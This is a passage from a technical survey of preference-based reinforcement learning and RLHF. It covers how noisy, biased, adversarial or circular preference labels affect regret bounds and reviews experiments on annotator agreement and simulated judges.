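Chowdhury and colleagues prove that flips multiply the bound on the policy's error by 1/(1 − 2ε), so reaching the same bound takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. Their bound also contains a factor like κ, which accounts for the added error from lopsided pairs.

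They compare this with two other losses. One is label smoothing, which Mitchell proposed for DPO as conservative DPO. It uses (1 − ε)·ℓ(x) + ε·ℓ(−x), with a plus sign where the robust loss has a minus. The flips already shrink the gaps, and by our calculation label smoothing shrinks them again. At ε = 0.1, a gap of 5 becomes 2.1 if the flips are ignored and 1.5 with label smoothing.

The other loss is the likelihood with label flips built in, as in Christiano and colleagues' reward model. Chowdhury and colleagues object that its average differs from the DPO loss on clean labels. It does, but the estimate is still correct. With unlimited labels, the loss is smallest at the true reward gap, because only there does the predicted win rate match the observed one.

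The robust loss has a practical weakness that this likelihood largely avoids. If a trajectory wins at least a share 1 − ε of its duels, the robust loss keeps falling at a steady rate as the estimated gap grows. At a true gap of 5 and ε = 0.1, this happens in about half of all batches of 100 duels. In a dataset with one label per pair, the observed win rate is always 100%, so only limits on the model, which the proof assumes, keep the estimated gap from growing without bound.

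Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method by training a model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They used 10,000 pairs of continuations, treated a sentiment classifier's output as the true score, and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO had an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. Ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and label smoothing 0.83. When they trained a separate reward model first, the robust loss again did best, with 0.94, but label smoothing (0.87) beat the ordinary loss (0.78).

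These results are better than the theory suggests, since a flip rate of 40% should require 25 times as many labels. But the task was easy, because every label favoured the higher-scoring review before the flips, so the judge added no noise. The researchers also generated the flips exactly as the method assumes.

Other methods don't need a constant flip rate. Shi, Liang and colleagues, in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, describe two from 2024. R³M treats wrong labels as rare outliers, and its guarantee holds only if their number grows more slowly than the dataset. ROPO filters out suspicious comparisons or gives them less weight. Bad data can also come from the responses instead of the labels. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) tested DPO with a starting model trained partly on low-quality text. The final model earned clearly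 less reward for the same distance from its starting point, until that distance became large.

### Judges who are systematically off

Random flips treat all trajectories alike, but many real mistakes don't. One annotator may like long answers, and another may have misunderstood what counts as safe. Shi and colleagues model this with M sources that all label the same pair in each of K episodes. An ideal judge would prefer the agent's run with probability p*ₖ in episode k, and source m does so with probability pₖᵐ. For every source,

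Σₖ₌₁ᴷ | pₖᵐ − p*ₖ | ≤ ω

ω is called the *imperfection budget*. A source may be badly wrong in a few episodes or slightly wrong in many, and its errors may depend on anything that has happened so far. The agent always duels a fixed reference policy, and regret measures the shortfall in the ideal judge's probability of preferring the agent's run.

They prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of

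max( √(K/M), ω )

and they give one case for each term. In the first case the sources are perfect, one action wins slightly more often than the others, and the agent has to find it. M labels per episode reduce the variance by a factor of M, so the regret falls by √M.

In the second case there are two actions. The better one should win with probability ½ + ω/K and the other with probability ½, but the sources label every comparison by tossing a fair coin. This stays within the budget, because each source is off by at most ω/K per episode. The labels contain no information, so the agent picks the wrong action half the time and loses ω/K each time. Over K episodes its regret is ω/2, however many sources it has.

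### How pooling labels can multiply the damage

The obvious approach is to average the M labels, fit a model to the averages and explore with a confidence set that allows only for random noise. Shi and colleagues give an example in which this approach has regret of at least min(ω√K, K), up to logarithmic factors. For the crucial step, they rely on known results for bandits with corrupted rewards.

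A wrong label does the most damage when the agent has little other data. Suppose the tea robot has seen 5,000 duels about the rug and five about spills. Two wrong labels about the rug barely change the robot's reward estimate, but two about spills change it a lot, and the robot then acts on that estimate for thousands of episodes.

The remedy is to give less weight to labels on unfamiliar comparisons. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, use a simple version of this weight:

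w = min( 1, a/u )

Here u is the agent's uncertainty about the duel and a is a threshold. Regret is at most the confidence radius times the sum of the uncertainties. The radius is about √d for random noise alone, and the uncertainties add up to about √(dK).

Without weights, a label that is off by δ can shift the fit by up to uδ, in the same units as the radius. Since u can be close to 1, the total shift can reach ω. A safe radius would therefore be √d + ω, and multiplying it by √(dK) gives a term of order ω√(dK).

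With weights, each label shifts the estimate by at most aδ, so the total shift is at most aω. Choosing a = √d/ω limits this to √d, so the radius only doubles. The agent now learns more slowly from unfamiliar duels, but this adds a limited amount of regret. For a duel with reduced weight, u = wu²/a, and by the elliptical potential lemma the values of wu² add up to about d. The uncertainties in these duels therefore add up to about d/a = ω√d. Multiplying by the radius gives regret of about dω, with no factor of √K.

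Shi and colleagues use a more general weight that also works for nonlinear scores. It depends on how much the plausible reward functions disagree about the new duel compared with the earlier ones. Shi and colleagues weight the transition data in a similar way, because wrong labels influence which policies the agent runs and therefore which transitions it collects.

If the agent knows the transition dynamics and scores are linear in d features, the regret is at most d√(K/M) + dω, up to logarithmic factors. This bound depends on K, M and ω in the same way as the lower bound.

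### A case with numbers

If we leave out constants, logarithms and d, the average deviation over K = 10,000 episodes is 0.2 percentage points per episode when ω = 20 and 2 percentage points when ω = 200.

| Sources M | Noise term √(K/M) | Bound with ω = 20 | Bound with ω = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 300 |
| 4 | 50 | 70 | 250 |
| 25 | 20 | 40 | 220 |
| 100 | 10 | 30 | 210 |

With naive pooling, regret could be as high as 2,000 for ω = 20 and 10,000 for ω = 200, which is the maximum possible over 10,000 episodes. When ω = 20, adding sources helps a lot until there are about 25. When ω = 200, going from one source to 100 reduces the bound by less than a third.

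Adding sources helps little once the average deviation exceeds 1/√(KM). With four sources, this threshold is half a percentage point, a very strict standard for human judges. If a source is off by a constant amount b in every episode, then ω = bK, and the bound on average regret per episode never falls below b. The second lower-bound case shows that no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

The comparison changes when the agent also has to learn the dynamics, because the bound then includes another term, √(H²D³K), where D is the number of features that describe the transitions. With H = 10 and D = 3, this term is about 5,200, much larger than anything in the table. More judges don't reduce it, because they all watch the same run and the agent sees each transition only once. The rate in the paper's abstract, √(K/M) + ω, omits this term.

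The algorithm also needs an upper limit on ω. If the true ω exceeds it, the guarantee no longer holds. Shi and colleagues suggest √(K/M) as a default, which at most doubles the bound for perfect sources.

### Why more annotators don't remove a shared bias

Averaging M independent labels divides the variance by M but does not reduce any error that all the annotators share. If everyone's preference probability is 5 percentage points too high, the average is also 5 points too high. On an even duel, the random error of the average falls to 5 points at M = 100, and adding more annotators hardly improves the average.

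Suppose everyone judging the tea robot watches through the same camera, which hides one spill in three. They mistake those runs for dry ones, so spills beat the long route 23% of the time instead of 3%. The robot estimates the gap between the long route and a spill as 1.2 instead of 3.5, rates the short route 0.07 above the long one, and chooses it. A thousand viewers would teach the robot the same mistake, but a second camera could correct it. (This example is ours.)

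Many biases differ between annotators. If they point in different directions, they partly cancel, so it is better to collect a few labels from each of many people than many labels from each of a few. The budget of Shi and colleagues doesn't capture this benefit, because it limits each source separately and has to cover the worst case, in which all the sources are biased in the same direction.

The model also assumes that annotators' random errors on a given pair of trajectories are independent. If the errors of any two annotators have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because everyone finds the same moment of the video confusing, averaging labels from even an unlimited number of annotators reduces random error no more than averaging labels from ten independent ones.

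### Labels flipped by an adversary

An adversary who chooses which labels to flip can do far more damage than chance. In the model of Di, He and Gu, the adversary sees the pair and the judge's answer, and may flip up to C labels in T rounds. Their algorithm, RCDB, uses the weights described above with C in place of ω. Its regret is of order

κ · ( d√T + dC )

up to logarithms. Their matching lower bound uses a link with the same shallow slope everywhere, even for equal options.

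The logistic link is steep for equal options, so a second algorithm, RCDB-S, does better. It estimates the slope separately for each duel, and its regret is of order

B^1.5 · d√T + κBdC

plus an early term that doesn't grow with √T. Scores here lie between −B and B. The factor κ is gone from the √T term but still multiplies C, because the adversary can wait for a lopsided duel, where a single upset suggests that the score gap is much smaller than it is.

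The damage depends much more on which labels are wrong than on how many. With B = 2, κ is 57, and by our calculation about 25 flips in a million rounds add as much to the bound as the whole √T term. The early term, roughly κ²d²B², is larger than either, at about 115,000 for d = 3. Random flips at a rate of 10% would reverse about 100,000 labels over a million rounds but raise the long-run regret only by a factor of about 1.25 if the agent compares options directly.

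An adversary who must act before seeing the agent's choice is weaker. For a finite list of options, Di, He and Gu cite an algorithm whose regret includes C only as an added term, with no multiplier.

If the agent doesn't know C, it has to guess a tolerance. The bound holds if C is below this tolerance, but the regret may grow in proportion to T if C is above it. This trade-off is unavoidable against an adversary this strong. Di, He and Gu cite a proof that an algorithm with nearly optimal regret on clean data can't keep its regret sublinear once C is of order √T or more.

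### Corrupted datasets

Agents that learn from a fixed dataset can't collect more labels where the existing ones seem unreliable. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can inspect the dataset and change a fraction f of the pairs in any way, including the trajectories' features. Its method uses *trimmed* maximum likelihood, which alternates between fitting the weights to the pairs it has kept and keeping the fraction 1 − f of pairs that those weights fit best. When the data cover some features poorly, the method builds a set of plausible rewards and looks for a policy that does well even under the least favourable one.

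How far the final policy can fall short depends on how well the dataset covers the possible behaviours:

- about f, if the data cover every direction in feature space well
- about √f or f^(1/4), under two weaker conditions that concern mainly the behaviour of a good policy

For f = 0.01, these are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32. More data doesn't reduce them, because the number of pairs the attacker changes grows with the dataset. The factors multiplying them are also large. For the √f bound the main factor is H²d^1.5, so with ten steps and three features the bound is informative only if the attacker has changed fewer than about one pair in 900 (our estimate, ignoring constants).

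Trimming can also make the agent overestimate gaps, because the pairs that fit worst include honest labels in which the worse trajectory won. The agent uses the frequency of these upsets to estimate the size of a gap. If nobody has tampered with the data and the agent trims 5% anyway, it estimates a gap of 2 as about 2.5. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) studies corrupted preference data in settings with several agents.

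### The wrong link function

A wrong link also causes a systematic error, even if the judge is honest. As shown earlier, assuming the logistic curve for a judge who follows Thurstone's model can produce the wrong policy. The regret guarantee fails even before the mismatch is large enough to change which policy is chosen.

The proofs all rely on the confidence set containing the true weights. The set shrinks as labels arrive, but the error from the wrong curve stays the same size. With Thurstone's judge and a true gap of 1, the estimate settles at 0.89. After about 1,700 duels, an ordinary 95% interval around 0.89 no longer contains 1. The agent may then permanently drop the best policy, and its regret can grow in proportion to T. The very wide confidence sets of LPbRL would take much longer to exclude the true weights, which gives some unintended protection.

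We can also express the error as an imperfection budget. At a gap of 1, the two curves differ by 2.2 percentage points, which adds up to ω = 220 over 10,000 episodes. This budget treats the wrong link as the worst possible error of its size, which is usually too pessimistic. For example, if the agent chooses the compared options directly and has a separate score for each, it can still identify the better one with any increasing symmetric link.

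### Preferences that go in circles

Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. No scores can reproduce this cycle, whatever link function is used. An agent that compares all three pairs equally often will conclude that A, B and C are equally good. If it compares only A with B and B with C, a logistic link puts A 0.81 above C and predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, but A wins only 40% of the time. The fitted scores depend on which duels the agent chose, so score regret no longer measures anything about the judge.

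Regret then requires another definition of the best option, and Akash and colleagues consider two. A *Condorcet winner* beats or ties with every other option in a direct duel. It may not exist, and they note that one well-known dataset of search rankings has none. A *Borda winner* has the highest average win rate against a randomly chosen opponent, and at least one always exists.

Learning is slower under the more general definition, the Borda winner. With N options and preferences that may change arbitrarily from round to round, regret over T rounds grows like √(NT) against a Condorcet winner, but no algorithm can do better than N^(1/3)·T^(2/3) against a Borda winner. Halving the average regret therefore takes eight times as many duels for Borda winners, compared with four times as many for Condorcet winners. Borda regret grows faster because the agent has to learn how each option does against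 all the others, including bad ones, and it incurs regret whenever it plays a bad one.

An agent that always duels the same fixed trajectory never runs into a cycle, because it can rank the other trajectories by their win rates against that opponent. But the ranking depends on the opponent. In the cycle above, A ranks first against B, B against C, and C against A.

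## How noisy are real comparisons, and what does the noise do in experiments?

A group's preferences can be circular even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose three people rank the same options from best to worst, one as A, B, C, another as B, C, A and the third as C, A, B. The group then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. Randomness in a set of labels can therefore come from several people wanting different things, as well as from one person answering differently on different days.

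### How often do people agree?

Researchers measure one person's inconsistency by showing them the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to a question of their own, one that used their personal details and one that didn't. Ten participants returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

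If a person picks the first answer with probability p each time, two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)². A match rate of 68% therefore corresponds to p = 0.8, or a score gap of about 1.4. Pairs rated "much better" correspond to p = 0.85, and pairs rated "slightly better" to p = 0.71. These conversions are ours and treat all the pairs in a group as equally close. The sample is small, and the two groups differ by only about 1.4 standard errors. A second answer of "about the same" also counted as a mismatch, even though it isn't a reversal.

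How often people agree depends heavily on the question. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, and pairs of them agreed 56.0% of the time (n = 288 after attention checks), compared with 50% for coin flips. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators followed a detailed protocol with four possible answers, and all three gave the same answer on 70 of 100 pairs.

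The amount of noise also depends on whether people can call a tie. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas gave the same answer only 44.0% of the time, with a confidence interval from 30% to 58%. But they picked opposite winners in only 10% of cases, because most disagreements involved one person calling a tie. Without a tie option, those people would have had to pick a winner, and many of their labels would have been close to random.

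Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, cite a 2023 finding that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, were noisy, which is no better than the older rates. The 2024 paper defines noisy labels as ones that disagree with a reference, such as experts' choices.

### Which kind of noise does the model describe?

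The Bernoulli duel model describes one judge with fixed scores who makes a fresh random error each time. It can also describe a crowd, but only under stricter conditions. Suppose 60% of people always prefer A to B and the other 40% always prefer B. If a new person supplies each label, the labels look like flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, but if one person supplies them all, every label is the same. Even with a new person each time, the crowd's win rates may form a cycle like the one above.

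People can be consistent in their own judgments and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were. Their ratings changed little when they saw a pair again in reverse order, but agreement between annotators was low (0.373 for overall similarity, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Although they rated similarity rather than preference, the results show why checking whether people repeat their own answers can't replace checking whether they agree with each other.

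Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give one reason for this pattern. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can be completely consistent and still disagree with the other, because they are answering different questions. In that case, collecting more labels won't help, and researchers should rewrite the instructions instead.

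Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that some labels express no preference at all. They cite Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. In their analysis of two datasets of human feedback, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This suggests that the inconsistent ratings leaned in one direction, since errors that cancel out wouldn't normally shift an average that far. Some of the shift may reflect real differences in values, though, because the remaining annotators aren't a random sample of the original group.

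### Do mistakes fade as the gap grows?

Under the logistic link, two people who assign the same scores should agree in 61% of duels at a gap of 1, 79% at a gap of 2 and 99% at a gap of 5. In the persuasion study, agreement didn't rise with the gap. It was 58.4% for small gaps, 51.5% for medium ones and 58.3% for large ones. However, the gaps came from a language model's earlier judgments, so they may partly measure qualities that people don't care about.

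There is weak evidence that disagreement is more common in close duels. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two responses before choosing. Those who went back and forth between the responses at least twice disagreed with other annotators more often. If going back and forth indicates a close duel, the result fits the model, but it doesn't show the shape of the curve.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tests the shape more directly, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply, so if A beats B two to one and B beats C three to one, A should beat C six to one. The paper reports that this rule fails for similar language models, which voters tell apart more decisively than the rule predicts.

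Correlated errors would explain this. If a voter misjudges two similar models in the same direction, the errors partly cancel in the comparison. The paper estimates correlations of 0.44 to 0.63 for related models, assuming a correlation of 0.3 for unrelated ones. By our calculation, this is equivalent to multiplying β by 1.1 to 1.4 for related pairs. A single β could also be wrong for the tea robot, because two runs that differ only in the last turn are probably easier to compare than two runs by different routes.

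A language model's win rate is an average over many questions with different score gaps, so it can depart from the logistic curve for the same reason as the win rates of the tea robot's routes. The Arena result therefore doesn't show that the curve fails for individual answers.

The delivery game of Knox and colleagues is closer to the setting of the theorems, because people compared pieces of trajectories whose rewards were known. Even among pairs with the same reward gap, choices depended on how promising the start and end positions were (rank correlation about 0.3), so no curve based on the reward gap alone, logistic or otherwise, can fully describe people's choices.

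This dataset can't show whether mistakes disappear at large gaps. Hitting a sheep in the game lost the player 50 points, and Knox and colleagues removed everyone who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. This reasonably excludes people who misunderstood the game, but it also removes the upsets that would distinguish the plain logistic curve from one with a floor of random mistakes. Attention checks in other studies have the same effect. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of its 972 main judgments, partly because of failed checks.

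The similarity study included pairs of identical responses as a check, and in one round 15 of 16 judgments gave them the top rating. One slip in 16 is consistent with a true slip rate anywhere from 0.2% to 30%. We estimate that about a hundred duels at a known gap of 5 would usually be enough to distinguish the plain logistic curve from the 5% floor in Christiano and colleagues' reward model, if the researchers kept everyone's answers. The logistic curve predicts fewer than one upset in a hundred such duels, while the model with the floor predicts between five and six.

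### The simulated judges of B-Pref

Human labels are expensive, so most experiments with robots replace the person with a program that has access to the true reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a standard test. It starts with an oracle that always picks the segment with the higher total reward, then changes one thing about the oracle at a time.

| Judge | Behaviour | Does it satisfy the Bernoulli duel model? |
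|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the higher total reward | Only as the limit of very large β |
| Stoc | Follows the logistic link with β = 1 | Yes |
| Mistake | Oracle, but reverses 10% of its answers | No, because the worse segment wins 10% of duels at any gap |
| Myopic | Oracle, but each step counts 10% less than the next one | No, because it uses a different score and makes no random errors |
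| Skip | Oracle, but declines to answer if both segments are poor | No, because its answers contain no randomness |
| Equal | Oracle, but calls a tie when the gap is small | No, because it gives a third answer |

Only Stoc satisfies the model, but short-sightedness and skipping would be compatible with it if the judge also made logistic errors. A short-sighted judge's scores would favour the end of each segment. In a 50-step segment, the first step would have less than 1% of the last step's weight. An agent could learn these scores perfectly and still have high regret under the true ones. Skipping wouldn't bias the remaining labels, because whether a pair is skipped depends on the segments and not on the judge's answer.

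Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. PrefPPO is an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. PEBBLE first lets the agent practise reaching many different states, so that its early comparisons are varied. It also recalculates the rewards of all its past experience whenever the reward model changes. Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal judges, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc.

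The poor results with Stoc are consistent with the regret theorems, since neither algorithm explores in the way the proofs require and the bounds are uninformative for small numbers of duels. The results show that practical methods can struggle with noise even when they fit exactly the right link function. Label smoothing didn't help with wrong labels in these experiments.

On the four-legged robot, the agent learned more from the Equal judge than from the Oracle, possibly because a tie shows that the gap is below a threshold. Choosing pairs that the reward model was unsure about also gave higher returns than choosing pairs at random, although the Equal judge then labeled more pairs as ties. This fits the earlier calculation that close duels are the most informative about the size of a gap.

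B-Pref divides the trained agent's true return by the return of an agent trained on the true reward. This ratio is closer to simple regret than to the cumulative regret in most of the theorems, because an agent that performs badly for most of its training can still get a full score at the end.

### Errors that depend on the trajectories

B-Pref's Mistake judge is equally likely to be wrong about any pair, but a person is more likely to confuse two trajectories that look alike or to miss a detail that is hard to see. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulated judges that make such errors. They reversed between 10% and 40% of the correct labels, choosing which ones to reverse based on a feature of the trajectories.

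Their main test used RIME, an algorithm designed to detect wrong labels, on three simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite. The table gives the average final return over five runs with 30% of the labels reversed. The standard deviations range from about 70 to 230.

| Which labels were wrong | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs with very different motor forces | 625 | 440 | 216 |
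| Pairs of similar trajectories | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs that the reward model rated as close | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar pairs that the reward model also rated as close | 369 | 295 | 156 |

RIME compares each label with its current reward model's prediction. It keeps labels that fit the prediction and reverses those that strongly contradict it. This works for random errors because many of them fall on lopsided duels. If the reward model gives a trajectory a 99% chance of winning and the label says it lost, the log-loss is 4.6. But if the model gives it a 50% chance, the log-loss is 0.69 whether the label is right or wrong, so RIME can't detect the error.

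Errors that depend on a feature of the trajectory cause a second problem, because the reward model can learn them. If the judge always overrates runs with large motor forces, the model will learn to overrate them too. The wrong labels then match the model's predictions, and the correct ones look like errors.

Li and colleagues' judge also mislabels every pair of runs whose difference is below a threshold, which no increasing link function in the Bernoulli duel model can reproduce. Repeating a duel gives the same wrong answer, whereas the errors of a careless judge, who guesses when two runs are nearly equal, average out.

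Li and colleagues report that at a noise level of 10%, feature-dependent errors did more damage than random ones 83% of the time, which matches 20 of the 24 comparisons in their final returns. By our count, the number is 11 at 20% noise, 18 at 30% and 16 at 40%, so the pattern is less consistent at higher noise levels. The main exception is Walker, where errors about similar trajectories often did less harm than random errors, probably because confusing two runs of nearly equal value matters little.

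They also compared RIME with three methods that don't try to detect wrong labels: PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE. SURF often did worst, possibly because it labels extra pairs with its own reward model and so multiplies existing errors. RIME came first in 6% of cases on HalfCheetah, 37% on Walker and 44% on Quadruped. If the four methods were equally good, each would come first 25% of the time, so RIME's record is poor only on HalfCheetah. Li and colleagues also tested robot-arm tasks from the Meta-world benchmark and concluded that feature-dependent errors are hard to detect there too.

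Two tests used vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, as judges. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, the smallest model was wrong 45.8% of the time, mostly about images that looked alike. The agent reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random. On a Meta-world task in which a robot arm pushes a football into a goal, even the largest model was wrong 29.6% of the time, and no agent learned the task. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent can learn, although Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once each.

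### Wrong labels in language-model training

In 2024, Gao and colleagues measured the effect of preference noise on language models at controlled rates. They used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model to summarize posts and to answer as a helpful assistant. A larger reward model supplied the true scores, and three simulated judges produced labels with error rates from 5% to 50%. One flipped correct labels at random, another followed the logistic link, and the third added a normally distributed error to each response's score. The third was equivalent to Thurstone's model because each response appeared in only one pair.

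At error rates below 30%, ten extra percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the original model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at an error rate of 45%, but training on completely random labels made the model worse.

The flip formula predicts roughly this pattern. Going from 10% to 20% random flips multiplies the number of labels needed by about 1.8, while going from 35% to 45% multiplies it by 9. With a fixed number of labels, performance should therefore drop little at first and then quickly as the flip rate rises.

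At the same error rate, the three judges did about the same harm. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' results, because none of the three systematically favours the worse response. The similarity of the logistic and Thurstone judges also fits the theory, since their curves differ mainly at large gaps. A win rate would miss some of the damage from random flips, because it measures only whether the new response is better, not by how much. Stronger regularization, which limits how far training can move or fit the model, generally didn't help, but discarding labels that a model was unsure about helped with some kinds of noise.

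Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (September 2026) asked in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* how much a language model can improve with more comparisons. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its labels. For each test question, each smaller model picked the response it rated highest from up to 8,192, and the large model scored that response.

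The predicted improvement grows like √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. In one set of runs the judge made no errors, and in another it followed the logistic link, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. That is close to the error rate of about 33% implied by the 56% agreement in the persuasion study, and well above the 20% implied by the repeat test.

The predicted curve still fitted the results with noisy labels, though less closely. The share of variation it explained (R²) fell from 0.992 to 0.951 for the smallest reward model and from 0.989 to 0.963 for the next size up. With noise, growth in proportion to log M fitted the smallest model's results equally well. These figures show that the improvement followed a similar shape with noisy labels, but not how much the noise reduced it.

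Aouad and colleagues suggest that with noisy labels it takes more comparisons for the predicted trend to become clear, but they didn't measure how many more. If the 33.6% were random flips, the flip formula would give about nine times as many labels. That is probably too high, because a logistic judge makes most of its errors on close pairs. Even a ninefold loss of data would lower √(log M) by only 9% at M = 300,000, where the curve is nearly flat, so this experiment is not very sensitive to the data lost to noise. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

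Both language-model experiments measure improvement over a starting policy, not regret. Aouad and colleagues also chose the number of responses to sample by checking the true scores, which a real learner can't see. More importantly, the models in both experiments learned from fixed sets of comparisons, so they never had to choose a duel or incur regret from a bad one. The simulations of GINOP and VACDB did measure regret while the agent chose its own duels, but their labels came from the same model of the judge that the theorems assume.
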